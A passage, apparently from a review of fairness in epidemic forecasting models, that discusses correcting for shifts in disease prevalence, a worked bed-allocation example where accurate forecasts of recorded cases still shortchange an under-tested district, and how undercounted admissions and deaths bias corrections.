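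Their remedy is to re-estimate how common sickness is from new data, without waiting for diagnoses, and reset the thresholds. In the example, a flagged share of 45% implies that (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 50% are sick. This works only while the model still flags 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people, so a variant with different symptoms could make the estimate wrong. It is also doubtful whether the authority should restore equal flagging when one group really is sicker.

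*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) proposes training classifiers whose behaviour stays stable when the mix of groups changes, which would remove the requirement to know future conditions. But a break that changes need within one group is a different kind of shift.

Fair forecasts of recorded cases can still produce an unfair decision. Suppose districts A and B each need 150 beds, but B has half as many tests and so records half as many cases. A perfect forecast of recorded cases has no error in either district, so it meets all three fairness goals. An authority that divides 300 beds in proportion to recorded cases gives A 200 and B 100, 50 fewer than B needs.

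Gerding and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using hospital admissions, which reflect the need for beds more closely than recorded cases do, but still miss people who never reach a hospital. Corrections that rely on deaths have a similar weakness because official figures miss some deaths. Smolyak and colleagues cite research showing that uncounted excess deaths indirectly caused by COVID-19 were three to four times as common among Black Americans.
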